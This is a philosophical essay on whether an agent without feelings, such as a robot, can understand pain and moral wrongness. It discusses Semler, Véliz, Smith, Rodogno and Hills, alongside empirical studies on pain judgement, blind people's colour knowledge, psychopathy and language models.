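Danziger compared the patients with controls who feel pain, but people who feel pain aren't very good at judging it in others either. Danziger cites a study in which emergency patients rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average, while the nurses about to look after them put it at 4.2. In another study, 738 people who had seen a general practitioner about pain marked its severity on a 100-millimetre line, and their doctors did the same. In 37% of cases the doctor's mark was more than 20 millimetres below the patient's.

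Doctors tend to underrate pain most when it is severe and has no obvious cause. In one study, hospital specialists read invented cases of back pain that included each patient's own rating. The doctors' estimates fell further below that rating when a scan showed no slipped disc, although pain often doesn't match visible damage. In an Israeli hospital, Jewish doctors and midwives rated Bedouin women's labour pain lower than Jewish women's, although both groups of patients reported about the same amount. A robot that accepted these patients' own reports would have made fewer mistakes, at least if the patients were honest.

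Experience of pain doesn't prevent such errors, but it may still reduce them. These studies don't rule out that the nurses would have guessed even lower than 4.2 if they had never felt pain. But they do show that a good judge of pain needs other things as well. Relatives of people with chronic pain, for example, read pain from faces better than a comparison group did, while physiotherapists who treated such patients did worse, though the relatives and physiotherapists had presumably felt everyday pain about equally often.

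An observer's own reactions can sometimes make it harder to judge another person's pain. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety studied people judging the pain of patients who are hurt by a soft touch but not by a needle. To judge correctly, an observer has to overcome the urge to wince at the needle, helped by brain regions that control attention. She uses information about the patients' nerves to correct her reaction. The robot could use the same information without having to overcome that urge.

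### Grading pain from outside

Semler borrows the philosopher Lidal Dror's point that what really matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, not exactly what the hurt feels like. An observer can learn a surprising amount about how much something hurts from the choices people make.

Suppose Tom has had two medical procedures, A and B, several times each. He tells his doctor that he would accept three minutes of A to avoid one minute of B, but not four. If his choices reflect only how bad the procedures feel, and if the badness of each minute adds to that of the minutes before, then a minute of B is three to four times as bad for Tom as a minute of A. The doctor can work this out without having had either procedure, and so could the robot.

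Both assumptions could be false. Tom may prefer A because B is embarrassing, or because the needle frightens him. The observer can ask whether he would choose differently if a sheet covered him, or if he couldn't see the needle. The assumption about time is harder to check. If pain adds up minute by minute, Tom should also accept six minutes of A to avoid two of B. If he refuses, perhaps because A becomes unbearable after five minutes, the calculation fails.

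Even if he accepts, the calculation may be wrong. Suppose the badness of each procedure grows with the square root of its length, so that four minutes are only twice as bad as one. Tom would then make the same choices, but the first minute of B would be only between 1.7 and 2 times as bad as the first minute of A. We can't tell from his choices between A and B which of these accounts is right. Without an assumption about how badness builds up over time, the doctor knows only that one minute of B is at least as bad for Tom as three minutes of A. If a longer stretch of A is always worse than a shorter one, she also knows that a minute of B is worse than a minute of A.

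People's choices can also go against their own experience. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 students chose the longer one. It involved more discomfort overall but ended less badly, which seems to have affected their memory of it. An observer who trusted their choices would conclude that the added pain had made the experience better, and the students seem to have concluded the same even though they had felt all of it.

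This arithmetic often doesn't matter. If Tom needs either three minutes of A or one minute of B, and both will do him equal good, his doctor can give him the one he prefers without knowing how much worse the other is.

The arithmetic does matter when the doctor has one dose of anaesthetic and two patients. Suppose Clara, who is about to have procedure B, makes all the same choices as Tom. B could still hurt her ten times as much as it hurts him. If a minute of A and a minute of B have the values 1 and 3 for Tom, and 10 and 30 for Clara, both would choose exactly as they do. Asking them to compare B with a pinprick won't help, because a pinprick may also hurt Clara ten times as much. Asking each of them to rate the pain out of 10 won't help either, because Clara may give a 6 to a pain that Tom would give a 9.

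To compare them, an observer has to look beyond their choices. Clara and Tom have similar nervous systems, so it would be strange if the same procedure hurt one of them ten times as much as the other for no reason. Brain scans offer more direct evidence. Coghill, McHaffie and Yen (2003), in *Neural correlates of interindividual differences in the subjective experience of pain*, found that people who rated the same heat as more painful also had stronger and more frequent responses in several brain regions. This suggests that the ratings reflected real differences in what people felt, not just in how they used the scale. To use brain activity as a unit for comparing Tom's pain with Clara's, someone would first have to show that equal activity means equal pain.

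A doctor who has had procedure B herself knows how bad it was for her. To apply this to Clara, she has to assume that Clara is like her. The robot has to assume that Clara is like Tom, or like the thousands of other patients whose records it has read. The robot's assumption seems no riskier, and it may be safer, because the doctor is only one person and may be unusually tough. Unlike the robot, she knows what a pain of that size is like. But to decide who gets the anaesthetic, she needs to know whose pain is greater, and she can't learn that from her own memory of B.

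### Crying, and other substitutes for suffering

Tom and Clara can answer questions, but with people who can't, an observer has to rely on outward signs. Véliz thinks that an agent without feelings will pursue those signs instead of what they stand for. In Véliz's example, a computer scientist wants an algorithm not to make people suffer, so she programs it not to make them frown or cry. This works until a child needs a vaccination. She can add an exception for vaccinations, but the algorithm is still following a substitute for morality and will go wrong whenever it meets a case she didn't foresee.

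The example is flawed because the vaccinated child really is suffering, and her tears are good evidence that the needle hurt. The algorithm goes wrong because it doesn't weigh a second of pain against a disease that could be far worse. An agent that could feel all of the child's pain might make the same mistake. To judge this case correctly, the algorithm needs information about measles, which it can get from a medical textbook.

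Véliz's argument would be stronger with a case in which people suffer without showing it. Daniel Dennett describes a real one involving curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. In the 1940s some doctors mistook it for a general anaesthetic and operated on patients who had been given nothing else. The patients lay still and quiet throughout, and complained afterwards that they had felt everything. An algorithm designed to prevent crying would have met its goal in these operations, even though the patients were in pain.

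But the doctors made the same mistake, even though they all knew what pain felt like. They relied on stillness and silence because they had no other signs to go on. They didn't know that curare paralyzes patients without relieving their pain, and they didn't believe the patients who told them. A doctor who had undergone a test under curare himself finally convinced them with his report. A robot could have learned the same fact from his report or from the patients' complaints.

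Feeling observers and the algorithm both use signs, but the algorithm treats the absence of crying as its goal, while the doctors treated it as evidence about pain. The doctors therefore had a reason to change their minds when better evidence came in. An agent with a third-personal concept of pain can also distinguish pain from crying and revise its judgments. It can understand that a paralysed patient may be in pain without showing it, and it can ask whether curare blocks the nerves that carry pain or only those that move the muscles. If it learns that curare blocks only movement, it will conclude that the silent patient is probably in agony.

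Studies of language models give a partial answer to how much an agent could learn about a concept like pain from words alone. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models came closest to people on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a thing is. They did less well on sensory features and worst on how people use their bodies to interact with things. Models that had also learned from images did better on features related to vision. In a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision pick the odd one out from sets of three everyday objects, millions of times. The choices fitted 66 underlying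 dimensions, which people could interpret and which grouped objects much as human minds do. These models are now several generations old, and neither study tested whether a model can judge how much someone is hurting. But the results suggest that text leaves out some of what people know about sensory matters, and that other sources of information can supply part of it. The benefit of learning from images can be explained without assuming that the models felt anything.

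Véliz's worry about unforeseen cases still has some force. If a new kind of clamp presses on the base of a fingernail and no patient has tried it yet, there are no reports to consult. A designer who has once caught her fingernail in a drawer will probably wince at the drawings. The robot has to reason from the density of nerves in the fingertip and from what people say about similar injuries, and if it reasons badly, it has no such reaction to alert it to the mistake. Danziger's patients were in much the same position when they watched the silent video clips, and many of them underestimated the pain.

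The designer's wince is less useful when the victim is unlike her. The doctors who operated on newborns without anaesthetic could hear them crying, but according to Danziger, people had long dismissed such cries as automatic reactions without conscious experience. An agent that took crying as strong evidence of pain would have asked for anaesthetic.

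## Does the concept of moral wrongness require moral feelings?

An agent could know that a baby is in pain, and that pain is bad, without thinking that it is wrong to operate on the baby without anaesthetic. To think that, it needs the concept of wrongness. Wrongness isn't a sensation, so the robot can't lack the feel of it as it lacks the feel of pain. But people usually feel guilty about their own wrongs and angry about other people's, and these feelings affect what they do. Some philosophers think that nobody could master the concept without such reactions. Véliz's moral zombies feel no guilt, shame or remorse. If those philosophers are right, a zombie that confesses to a theft doesn't fully understand what it means for the theft to be wrong.

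### The amoralist and the blind woman

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith discusses the amoralist, who calls the same acts wrong as everyone else does, but calling them wrong gives her no inclination to avoid them. She might agree that it is wrong to leave an injured cyclist in the road, yet drive on without any reluctance.

Motivational internalists think such a person is impossible, because anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least slightly motivated to do it. Smith's *The Refined Moral Problem* states a weaker version, on which she will be motivated if other things are equal. This leaves room for someone with severe depression, who may judge that she ought to get up and feed the baby but feel no pull to do it. Externalists think the amoralist is possible even if she has no such condition. David Brink, an externalist, complained that internalists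 don't take the amoralist seriously enough.

R. M. Hare answered that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong". He means only that it is the sort of thing other people call wrong. An amoralist might also think that other people apply their own moral code badly. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman (1999) sees no difficulty in this, since an atheist can likewise think he interprets the Bible better than believers do.

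Smith offers a different comparison, with a woman blind from birth who has a device that lets her detect the colours of things by touch. She calls the same things red as sighted people do, and does so because of the same properties of those things. She isn't reporting what other people call red, and could correct a sighted friend who had misjudged a scarf in bad light. Even so, some philosophers deny that she has the concept of red or has mastered the word, because they think mastery partly consists in having the right visual experiences in the right conditions. Others disagree, and her reliability won't settle the matter, since both sides already accept it.

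According to Smith, the amoralist's skill at sorting right acts from wrong ones likewise doesn't show that she has mastered the word "wrong", because internalists think mastery also requires motivation. Brink's argument assumes they are mistaken. Smith concludes that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail".

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, though it does show that Brink begged the question. Externalists can make the same complaint about Smith, since anyone who thinks that the blind woman has the concept of red will see no reason to deny the amoralist the concept of wrongness. Even someone who agrees with Smith about red needs a further reason to think that motivation is related to "wrong" as visual experience is to "red", rather than as hunger is to "edible". A woman who has lost her appetite can still tell you which mushrooms are edible, and she means more than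 that other people call them edible.

Smith argues separately for internalism on the grounds that people's motives reliably change when their moral judgements do. In the encyclopedia's example, Jones thinks that abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson then persuades her that it is permissible, and we would expect her to stop protesting. This fits both the internalist explanation, that moral judgements motivate by their nature, and the externalist one, that Jones had wanted all along to do what was right.

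Externalists have also tried to shift the burden of proof. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir describes Patrick, who could help a persecuted stranger at no risk to himself. He agrees that he is morally obliged to help, but he can't be bothered. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists bear the burden of proof, because they rule out in advance that Patrick means what he says and is simply unmoved. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, responds by giving Patrick a twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then does. In her case, externalists rule out in advance that her judgement was bound to motivate her, so which side bears the burden depends on which twin we start with.

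Bromwich's point also applies to the burden of proof that Semler places on those who think feelings are necessary. One could start with ordinary people, whose moral judgements and moral feelings occur together, and ask Semler to show that they would still make these judgements without the feelings.

But the robot need not be an amoralist. Semler describes it as having desires, including the desire that other people be well off, and understands a desire by what it does, not by how it feels. Lenman, who defends internalism, similarly counts as a desire any state whose aim is that the world come to match it. A robot that judged an act wrong and was therefore disposed not to do it would meet that condition without feeling anything. Internalism is a problem for the robot only if the motivation has to be felt, and Smith's example of the blind woman gives no reason to think it does.

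### Knowing when guilt is warranted

In *Robots and the Limits of Morality* (2016), Raffaele Rodogno argues more directly that feelings matter. According to Semler, he argues that we can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly only if we have mastered when certain emotions are warranted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* calls people "judgment sentimentalists" if they think that moral judgements consist at least partly of emotional or similar responses, or are about such responses. Rodogno is a neo-sentimentalist. Neo-sentimentalists typically hold that to think an act is wrong is, roughly, to think that the person who did it ought to feel guilty and that others would be right to be angry.

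You don't have to feel the emotion each time you judge an act wrong. A man who reads about a murder over breakfast may be calm and still think that the murderer ought to feel guilty. So the robot's calm isn't a problem in itself, but it's unclear whether the robot could tell when guilt is warranted if it had never felt guilty about anything.

Rodogno also gives the example of a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, presumably including that a scarlet thing is red and not green. But Rodogno thinks she can't grasp how colours relate to states such as happiness, tiredness and calm, because these connections depend on how the colours look. In the same way, an agent without moral emotions would fail to grasp some of what is involved in an act being wrong.

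This improves on Smith's version because it specifies what the blind woman can't do, which Ball demanded of anyone who appeals to a lack of mastery.

Lenman tells a story that makes the same idea more vivid, although he uses it to defend internalism. The inhabitants of a distant planet never eat, and don't know that anything does. Their scientists study a property, G, purely out of curiosity. All and only the things with G happen to be delicious to us, so our chefs would welcome the results. But the scientists have no concept of deliciousness, so they have not been studying it, and however much they learn about G, they will never know that these things are delicious.

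However, these scientists have never heard of anyone who eats, so they can't learn about deliciousness from others, the way the receptionist with no sense of smell learned about durians. Semler's robot, by contrast, has many people who can tell it about guilt.

Wrongness also depends less on our reactions than deliciousness does. If everyone permanently lost the taste for mangoes, mangoes would no longer be delicious, but if everyone stopped feeling guilty about torture, torture would still be wrong. Neo-sentimentalists can agree, because they say that torturers *ought* to feel guilty, whether or not they do. But their guilt is presumably appropriate because they caused someone terrible pain for no good reason, and the robot can know that.

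Rodogno could reply that it takes a moral sense to see which facts make guilt appropriate, much as it takes a sense of humour to see which jokes are funny. Someone who had never been amused might learn a lot about timing and puns, and even predict when an audience would laugh, but we would still hesitate to let him judge a comedy competition. This seems to me the best case for Rodogno's view, but moral arguments don't work much like jokes. Explaining a joke rarely makes it funny, whereas a man who is told that his "harmless" prank got a cleaner fired may well be convinced that it was wrong, and may start to feel guilty only afterwards.

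### Is the bar too high?

Semler first replies to Rodogno that it is too strict to say the blind woman lacks the concept of red merely because she can't make some inferences. This is right if the question is whether she possesses the concept. People can possess a concept they understand badly, as Burge's patient did with arthritis, and the same seems true of moral concepts.

Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, applies Burge's approach to the amoralist. Internalists may be right that anyone who fully grasped a moral concept would be motivated by it. But people can make judgements with concepts they only partly grasp, so externalists are also right that an amoralist is possible. Sawyer borrows an example from Mark Greenberg. Alice is a libertarian philosopher who comes to believe that fairness is really equality, and that equality has no value. She still judges correctly which procedures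 are fair, but she is no longer inclined to act fairly for its own sake and no longer resents unfairness. It would be odd to say that she has lost the concept, since her theory is about fairness. Nor has she started using "fair" to mean only what other people call "fair".

Alice therefore has a moral concept without the feelings that usually go with it, but she used to have those feelings and may have learned the concept with their help. It is also easier to be indifferent to fairness than to wrongness. Some people think "It's unfair, but so what?", whereas someone who says "It's wrong, but that's no reason not to do it" sounds more like they have misunderstood what "wrong" means.

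Rodogno could give up the claim about possession and say instead that the robot doesn't understand wrongness. Bromwich uses another of Burge's characters, whom she names Albert, to show that someone can apply a concept correctly without understanding it. Albert can identify sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if someone sat on them. When he sees someone sitting on one, he thinks it must be an unusually sturdy work of art.

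The robot could be like Albert, but we would expect some sign of it. Albert says very strange things about sofas. The robot, as Semler imagines it, says that wrong acts call for an apology, that ignorance is sometimes an excuse, and that a thief ought to feel guilty. Bromwich concedes that an amoralist might also say only sensible things. So Albert's case shows that correct sorting isn't enough for understanding, which Semler can accept, but not that an agent could sort correctly, explain itself well, draw the usual conclusions and still not understand.

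### Deferring about right and wrong

If the robot's own grasp of wrongness were poor, perhaps it could defer to people who understand it better. David Merli's *Possessing Moral Concepts* (2009) shows that people share the concept of wrongness even though they disagree about which acts are wrong, which moral theory is true, and how much it matters if an act is wrong. If they didn't share it, they would be talking past each other rather than disagreeing. Merli uses this to argue against theories on which everyone who has a moral concept must draw the same inferences from it or give it the same practical importance.

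One way to explain such disagreement is to treat "wrong" like "elm". Schroeter and Schroeter write in *Metasemantics and Metaethics* that traditional moral realists think "morally right" works much like words for natural kinds, so all competent speakers refer to the same property. *Good on Twin Earth* defends a version of this idea, on which people's particular beliefs don't determine what moral terms apply to. A robot with odd or sketchy beliefs about wrongness could then still be thinking about wrongness, as Putnam was thinking about elms.

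But while Putnam could ask a botanist, it is less clear whom the robot should ask. When the doctor tells Burge's patient that arthritis occurs only in joints, the patient rightly defers. But if the minister, the judge and all the neighbours had told an abolitionist in 1800 that slavery wasn't wrong, she would have had no reason to conclude that she was misusing the word "wrong". Sawyer thinks that experts don't ultimately decide how we should apply any concept, even the concept of a penguin. They can help us only if they know more about penguins than we do. We can usually tell who knows more about penguins, but the people who claimed to be authorities on slavery were often wrong about it.

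A robot that always deferred to the people around it would have defended slavery in 1800. It would also be hard to distinguish from the criminal in front of the judge, since by "wrong" it would mean little more than "what they call wrong". Lenman points out that not everyone could use moral words that way. If each of us meant by "good" only what our neighbours consider good, they would mean what *their* neighbours consider good, and so on without end, and the word would have no content. So deference might give the robot the concept of wrongness, but the robot can't normally rely on it to decide what is wrong, and has to be able to reason about wrongness itself.

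### What people born blind know about colour

Semler's second reply is that Rodogno's blind woman can learn the inferences she is supposed to be missing. She can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and even which processes in the brain explain it. She might also work out for herself that people connect red with anger because blood and fire are red. We can check how much of this is true by studying people who have been blind from birth.

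Many blind people do know how colours are connected with feelings and temperatures. *How Do Blind People Know That Blue Is Cold?* (Jeroen van Paridon, Qiawen Liu and Gary Lupyan, 2021) found that patterns in ordinary text, such as which words tend to occur near each other, predicted how both blind and sighted people matched colours with adjectives. So language contains enough information for someone to learn these connections without sight. Rodogno's example seems to be something that blind people can learn rather well.

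They do less well on some simpler facts. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. The participants ranked animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour.

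This is surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering what others told them, they should have known most about colour. The researchers concluded that they had instead worked out what each animal is like from its kind and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and are shaped rather like birds, but it is much harder to infer in this way that elephants are grey.

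Kim, Bedny and colleagues followed this up in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). They asked people what colour various things are, how likely two things of the same kind are to share a colour, and why. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match than two cars. A banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, whereas a car can be any colour its owner likes. The two groups gave similar explanations and reasoned in similar ways about invented objects.

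The blind participants missed some facts about colour but understood how it works. Someone who had only memorised facts would have shown the opposite pattern, answering correctly about bananas but not knowing what to say about something new. The participants' pattern supports Semler on the point that matters most for wrongness, because a moral agent will keep meeting cases nobody has told it about. It would need to see, for example, that hitting a child for fun is wrong at any school, while coming to class without a tie is wrong only at a school that requires one.

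The blind people in these studies differ from the robot in what they have felt. A blind woman who learns that blue is calming has never seen blue, but she has been calm. When the robot learns that betrayal makes people resentful, it has felt neither. It can learn what resentful people do, such as withdrawing their trust and refusing apologies, but the studies don't test how far an agent could get with only that knowledge.

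Rodogno also argues that people need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness as they grow up. Semler replies that we usually form concepts without noticing, and that forming one doesn't feel like anything. This reply is weak, because a small boy may learn the concept by hearing his sister cry after he bites her and feeling awful, even though he doesn't feel himself forming it. Semler also says that an agent might learn the concept from examples or definitions instead. The colour studies make this more believable, since they show people reaching much the same understanding in a different way.

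### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Rodogno's claim is about using the concept of moral wrongness correctly. Semler's third reply is that we shouldn't just assume that an agent without moral emotions would use it incorrectly. The zombie example can't settle this, since a zombie uses concepts correctly by definition. But Semler also remarks that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately.

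Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested one such system in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They showed 299 American adults pairs of answers about whether and why certain acts were wrong, one written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. Without knowing which was which, participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including how intelligent and trustworthy they seemed. If GPT-4 had no feelings, as most people would assume, the experiment is evidence that an agent can talk sensibly about wrongness without them. But GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who do have moral feelings.

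Psychopaths offer a different kind of test because they typically feel little guilt or remorse and aren't much troubled by other people's distress. Researchers usually identify them with a checklist that a trained interviewer scores out of 40, often treating 30 or more as psychopathy. If Rodogno is right, they should have trouble with the concept of wrongness, and a well-known experiment seemed to show that they do.

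James Blair's *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995) compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders. Blair told them short stories in which a child at school broke either a moral rule, for example by hitting another child, or a convention, for example by talking in class. He asked whether each act was all right, how bad it was and why. Then he asked whether it would be all right if the teacher had allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

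The other offenders distinguished moral rules from conventions, but the psychopaths as a group did not. They were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when they explained why an act was wrong. They treated conventions as moral rules, saying that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Blair had expected the opposite, that they would treat moral rules as conventions and say that hitting was all right with the teacher's permission. He suggested that they wanted to seem reformed, which an inmate hoping for release has reason to do.

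If that is why they answered as they did, the experiment doesn't show that they couldn't tell the difference. Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to call everything a moral wrong in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners, with varying degrees of psychopathy, a list of acts and told them that half were moral wrongs and half broke only conventions, so calling every act a moral wrong would guarantee a poor score. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest, though some individual components of psychopathy predicted performance, as did IQ.

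The forced choice creates a new problem, because a prisoner who is told that half the acts are moral wrongs can succeed by working out which ones other people would put in that half. He may be using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, like the criminal who wants a shorter sentence. The result shows that people high in psychopathy can tell which acts count as moral wrongs, but an internalist can still deny that they judge those acts to be wrong. It does count against Rodogno, at least if he expects them to be unable to use "wrong" correctly.

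Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available results in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2018), and also found that psychopathy was only weakly related to how people make moral judgements and reason about them. But psychopaths can still feel fear, boredom and fury, and many are quick to resent an insult. Someone who has often felt wronged has more experience to help him understand wrongness than the robot does, even if he has never felt guilty.

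### What the comparison with autism shows

Philosophers have often compared psychopaths with autistic people, and have drawn opposite conclusions. Jeanette Kennett, in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), argued that autistic people lack empathy but can think carefully about what they ought to do and try hard to do it. If so, empathy isn't necessary for moral agency, and psychopaths must be missing something else, which Kennett thought was a concern to act for good reasons.

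*Affective Empathy as Core Moral Agency* (Elisa Aaltola, 2014) distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, the tendency to share the feeling. On Aaltola's account, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse. Since autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths are not, Aaltola concluded that moral agency requires affective empathy. The robot could have cognitive empathy but not affective empathy.

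Semler replies that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who know what is wrong and do it anyway. And if they aren't moral agents, their lack of affective empathy may not be the reason, because many of them are also bad at governing themselves. The comparison would support Aaltola only if the two groups were alike in every other relevant way.

Both arguments also rely on the outdated and mistaken view that autistic people as a group lack empathy. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) measured the brain responses of 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful shocks. Weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, and not with autism itself. Emma Kinnaird and colleagues (2019) later estimated that about half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about 5% of non-autistic people.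 Some of what earlier researchers attributed to autism may therefore have been due to alexithymia.

The claim that autistic people are poor at reading others needs qualifying too. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand *each other*, which he called the double empathy problem. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) tested this by having people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study by Crompton and colleagues (2025), with 311 participants, found no such disadvantage for mixed chains. It is therefore uncertain how much a mismatch between speaker and listener matters, but neither study found that autistic people were worse at passing on the story.

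Kennett's main example doesn't show that someone can be a moral agent without empathy, since many autistic people have as much empathy as anyone else. But Aaltola can't assume that autistic people are high in affective empathy, because they vary a great deal. The most useful people to study would be those, autistic or not, who rarely share other people's feelings but care about treating them well. Even they would not be quite like the robot, since someone with alexithymia usually has feelings but has trouble identifying them.

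Psychopaths don't fit the picture neatly either. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of hands touching, some affectionately and some painfully. The offenders' brains responded less than other men's when they simply watched, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. Perhaps psychopaths can share other people's feelings to some extent and usually don't bother. If so, their condition may be closer to Patrick's indifference than to an inability, and a robot that wanted other people to be well off would not share that indifference.

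## Does moral understanding require having felt something?

Véliz thinks that a robot, or any other agent without feelings, would not understand what it was sparing people even if it wanted them to be well off. Véliz argues that a responsible agent has to answer to other people for what it does, so it must be able to recognise their moral claims, such as the claim not to be hurt. To recognise that claim, it must know what its actions can do to someone's mind and body. Véliz holds that it can know this only if it knows from experience what pain is like.

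In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz argues that the person's struggle is merely an instruction to the robot, not a reason for it. One ground is that the robot has no desires, though the robot Semler imagines does. The other is that Véliz's robot doesn't know how it feels when your arms ache from carrying something heavy.

For Véliz, a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough for moral agency, so an agent need not have experienced every kind of pain. It does help to have been through something similar, which is why people in trouble often find special comfort in talking to someone who has.

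Véliz accepts partial possession too. A man at the bedside of a woman in labour doesn't know what labour feels like any more than the robot does, but Véliz still counts him as a moral agent. Both sides agree that a moral agent can lack much of the first-personal component of the concept of pain, but they disagree about whether it can lack all of that component.

If moral understanding requires having felt something, it is hard to say how much. Suppose engineers let the robot feel a single pinprick, then remove the device that let it feel but leave the memory. If one pinprick is enough, the robot has changed within a second from a tool into something that can commit murder, although it reasons and behaves just as it did before. If one isn't enough, we need to know what further experience would add. Véliz suggests that moral emotions may require some threshold of sensitivity to pain and pleasure,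 and reports that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But some of the people born unable to feel bodily pain were very concerned about other people's pain.

A minimum requirement can be real even if it is vague. Learning to swim takes some time in the water, though nobody can say exactly how much. But we know why swimmers need that time, and it is less clear why moral understanding would require having felt something.

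Another objection to Véliz is that groups can be moral agents although they have no feelings of their own. But groups have conscious members, and the objection relies on a very generous test, which is whether we can make sense of what something does by saying that it wants something. A philosophy department passes because we can say that it wants to attract good researchers. A chess computer also passes, since we can make sense of its moves by saying that it wants to win, but this doesn't show that it understands anything about right and wrong.

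### Explaining why an act is wrong

Semler distinguishes moral understanding from merely responding to moral reasons. Someone could follow a moral rulebook, giving each consideration the weight the book assigns, without any idea why the book is right. Semler compares this to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions.

The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential account of what such a person lacks in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Mary has thought hard about eating meat and tells her friend Eleanor that it is wrong because modern farming is cruel. The example assumes that Mary is right. Eleanor believes her, but can't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers treat better. Hills concludes that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong, because Mary told her,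 but doesn't understand why.

Hills lists six abilities that understanding requires. Suppose a pupil puts a drawing pin on his teacher's chair for a laugh. To understand why this is wrong, you must be able to follow someone else's explanation and to give one in your own words. If you hear only that the pin will hurt her and that he is doing it for a laugh, you must be able to conclude that it is wrong. If you hear only that it is wrong, you must be able to say why. You must also be able to draw the conclusion and give the reasons in similar cases, for example if he loosens the legs of the chair instead.

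Semler says that none of these abilities requires consciousness, because they are all abilities to reason and to apply moral concepts in new situations. This is most doubtful for the ability to recognize similar cases. Suppose the pupil finds a love letter the teacher wrote and reads it to the class. Most people see immediately that this is like the trick with the pin, and perhaps worse, even though it doesn't harm her physically. They have been jabbed and humiliated themselves, and they know that the two have something in common. The robot has to notice the similarity in some other way, but it could, because people say that both things "hurt", cry after both, and try to avoid both.

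The robot could also explain about as much as we can. If a child asks why it is wrong to hurt the teacher, most adults can say that pain feels awful but can add little else, and the robot can say the same. Adults can also recall the feeling they are describing, but Hills's list covers only what people can explain and infer.

The robot could therefore have all six abilities. Hills suspects that they are enough for moral understanding but is open to adding others. An opponent of Semler could add the ability to imagine what an act is like for its victim. That would exclude the robot, but only by definition, unless the opponent can say what an agent without this ability would fail to understand. Semler also discusses a more demanding definition from Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, on which moral agents have a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied" understanding of moral life, but doubts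 that most humans have such an understanding.

### Understanding without explanations

Hills's account may also be too demanding, as Sliwa (2017) argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. Sliwa's example is Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she notices what matters. If you ask her to explain herself, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Julie seems to understand right and wrong very well, though she explains them badly. Sliwa concludes that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that people can gain this knowledge through perception, imagination, emotion, reasoning or being told.

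Sliwa also thinks Hills can't account for what people learn from experience. George Orwell described walking behind a condemned man in Burma who, on his way to the gallows, stepped aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell wrote that until then he had never realised what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. Sliwa says Orwell saw this rather than working it out from premises.

Hutton, in *Moral Experience*, argues that if people get moral knowledge from experiences like this, the experiences are emotions. In that case, the robot couldn't learn about hanging the way Orwell did. It could notice the puddle and infer that the man was still looking after himself two minutes before his death, but it wouldn't be moved.

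However, Orwell was already a moral agent before he saw the prisoner avoid the puddle. He was serving in the colonial police, and if the hanging was wrong, he couldn't have excused his earlier part in it by saying that he hadn't yet had that experience. So he didn't need whatever he learned from it in order to have obligations. Véliz can accept this, because Orwell had presumably felt many other things by then.

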